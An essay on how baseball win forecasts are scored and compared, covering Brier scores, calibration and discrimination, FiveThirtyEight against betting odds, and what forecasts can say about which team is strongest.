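FiveThirtyEight evaluated its own forecasts in "Checking Our Work", and *Benchmarks* (2026), a page by a small baseball forecasting site, gives the figures. Over about 10,800 games from 2016 to 2020, FiveThirtyEight's Brier score was 0.2401, better than the 0.2489 of a forecaster who knew only how often home teams win. The forecasts were also well calibrated. Teams given a chance of about 60% won 61.3% of the time, and teams given about 45% won 45.5%.

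A well-calibrated forecaster's Brier score is 0.25 minus the average squared distance of the forecasts from 50%. FiveThirtyEight's score was 0.0099 below 0.25, and the square root of 0.0099 is about 0.10. Even these elite baseball forecasts therefore typically gave the favorite only about a 60% chance of winning.

Betting odds do slightly better. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) compares five sets of forecasts for all 25,165 games from 2010 to 2019. FiveThirtyEight launched its game forecasts only in 2016, so it must have calculated the earlier ones afterwards. The table gives each method's average improvement on a forecaster who always said 50%. Each figure is the midpoint of the range reported in the paper.

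| Forecast | Improvement on 50%, in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Closing betting odds | 0.0091 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.0075 |
| Teams' winning percentages, starting from last season's | 0.0013 |
| Statistical algorithm using only the current season's results | −0.0023 |

The odds beat FiveThirtyEight by between 0.0006 and 0.0027, a small margin but too consistent to be luck. The method based on winning percentages did poorly partly because it ignored home advantage. The last method did worse than a coin flip because it had little data in April and seems to have given that data too much weight.

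Other published models mostly fall in the same range. *Forecasting Outcomes of Major League Baseball Games Using Machine Learning* (Cui, 2020) reports that earlier models picked 55% to 60% of winners. *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting* (2024) describes a 2022 model that picked 56.6%, with a Brier score of 0.244. A model can easily do worse. The site behind *Benchmarks* built one in 2026 but decided not to publish its picks, because the model beat the site's target, a home-team baseline of 0.2488, in only 73 of 100 refits.

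A few studies report much better results, which deserve suspicion. Allen and Savala's best model picked 62.94% of winners with a Brier score of 0.2254. By the same arithmetic as before, its forecasts would typically be nearly 16 percentage points from 50%, compared with nine or ten for the betting odds. If a public model were that much more informative than the odds, bookmakers would have lost a lot of money to people using it. The most likely explanation is that the forecasts used information that wasn't available before the games. Many of the model's inputs are a team's statistics "for the given season", and if these are full-season totals, they include the game being predicted. Allen and Savala criticise an earlier study for a similar fault, since it trained and tested on the same season and reported an accuracy of 94%. Cui's own model picked 61.77% of winners in the same four seasons.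 He set out to use only information available before each game, but that figure is also hard to reconcile with the odds.

### Two good forecasters, two rankings

Calibration cannot determine which team is stronger, because two perfectly calibrated forecasters can rank the same teams in opposite orders. Suppose that teams A and B play only average opponents. A wins 60% of its games when its best pitchers are healthy, which is half the time, and 50% when they are hurt. B always has a 53% chance of winning. When A's pitchers are hurt, a forecaster who ignores injuries still gives A a 55% chance and ranks it above B, while one who tracks injuries gives A 50% and ranks it below B.

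One forecaster looks only at long-run records. He gives team A a 55% chance of winning and team B 53% every night, so he always ranks A first. Another forecaster reads the injury reports. She gives A 50% when its pitchers are hurt and 60% otherwise, and she always gives B 53%. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but she ranks B first whenever A's pitchers are hurt.

The Brier score can distinguish the two forecasters. In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) describe how analysts split the score into parts, including calibration and discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate wins from losses. These two forecasters are equally well calibrated, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from discrimination. On A's games he scores 0.2475 and she scores 0.2450. Her forecasts contain all the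 information in his and more, so when they disagree about which team is stronger, her ranking is the better one to use.

If the forecasts are five points apart, A would have to play about 1,600 games, or ten seasons, before the difference stood out from luck. If they are two points apart, A would have to play about 10,000 games. Analysts can pool all 30 teams to find out which forecaster is better overall, but they learn little about any one team that way.

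Even the scoring can be ambiguous when there are more than two outcomes. In an example from *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), Brazil wins a soccer match. One forecaster gave Brazil 50% and the other two outcomes 25% each, while another gave Brazil 55% and the other outcomes 45% and 0%. The first forecast gets the better Brier score because its errors are spread more evenly, but the second gets the better log score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome.

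*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) compared FiveThirtyEight's and FanGraphs' weekly forecasts of the 2022 division races. FiveThirtyEight had the better average Brier score, 0.087 to 0.098, and was ahead in five of the six divisions. The paper also treated each division as a betting contest between the two sites. By that measure, FiveThirtyEight's share of the credibility was 50.9%, almost a tie, and FanGraphs came out ahead in the National League East even though FiveThirtyEight had the better Brier score there. Six division races in one season are too few to show that either site forecasts better.

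### Real enough to rank by?

A defender of strength can say that this philosophy matters little, because ratings computed from past games predict new ones, and that makes them real enough to rank teams by. This is a good reply to the sceptic who thinks that strength exists only in a model. If ratings were pure invention, we would not expect them to beat a coin flip over 25,000 games, or expect forecasters who use results to agree as much as they do with forecasters who use player data.

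The predictions also tend to improve as evidence about the teams builds up. Cui reports that models built by Jia and colleagues picked the winner in 53% to 58% of games in April and May, and in 60% to 64% by August and September. A month has only about 400 games, so each figure is uncertain by two or three points, but the improvement is what we would expect if the models were gradually learning something about the teams.

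The reply proves less about the ranking itself. Some of a forecast's accuracy comes from home advantage and the day's starting pitchers, not team strength. A model could also name the wrong best team every year and still have an excellent score, because the score depends almost not at all on which team is first. Suppose a model reverses two contenders that are really three wins apart. Its forecasts are then off by about two percentage points in some 320 games, which raises its Brier score for the season by about 0.00005. The uncertainty in FiveThirtyEight's score, after five seasons, was about 25 times as large.

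We also can't define the strongest team as the one that the most accurate forecast would pick, because some of the information that improves a forecast has nothing to do with strength. Paine notes that the Dodgers had a 92% chance of losing at several moments in the seventh game of the 2025 World Series. That forecast was much better informed than anything published that morning, but nobody would take it as a measure of how good they were. With complete information, the forecast would be the result, and the ranking would be the standings. To keep strength separate from results, we have to decide what information a forecast may use, such as the roster and the ballpark, and what it may not, such as the score in the ninth inning.

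Strength therefore depends partly on a choice and partly on the world, much like inflation. Statisticians choose a basket of goods, and when two countries' inflation rates are close, a different basket can change which is higher, but the prices are still real. Similarly, once someone has chosen the conditions a baseball team plays under, some forecasts of its chances can be better than others, and enough new games will show which. The Dodgers played only 17 games in the 2025 postseason, and those games suggest that a forecast based on their 93 wins was too low.
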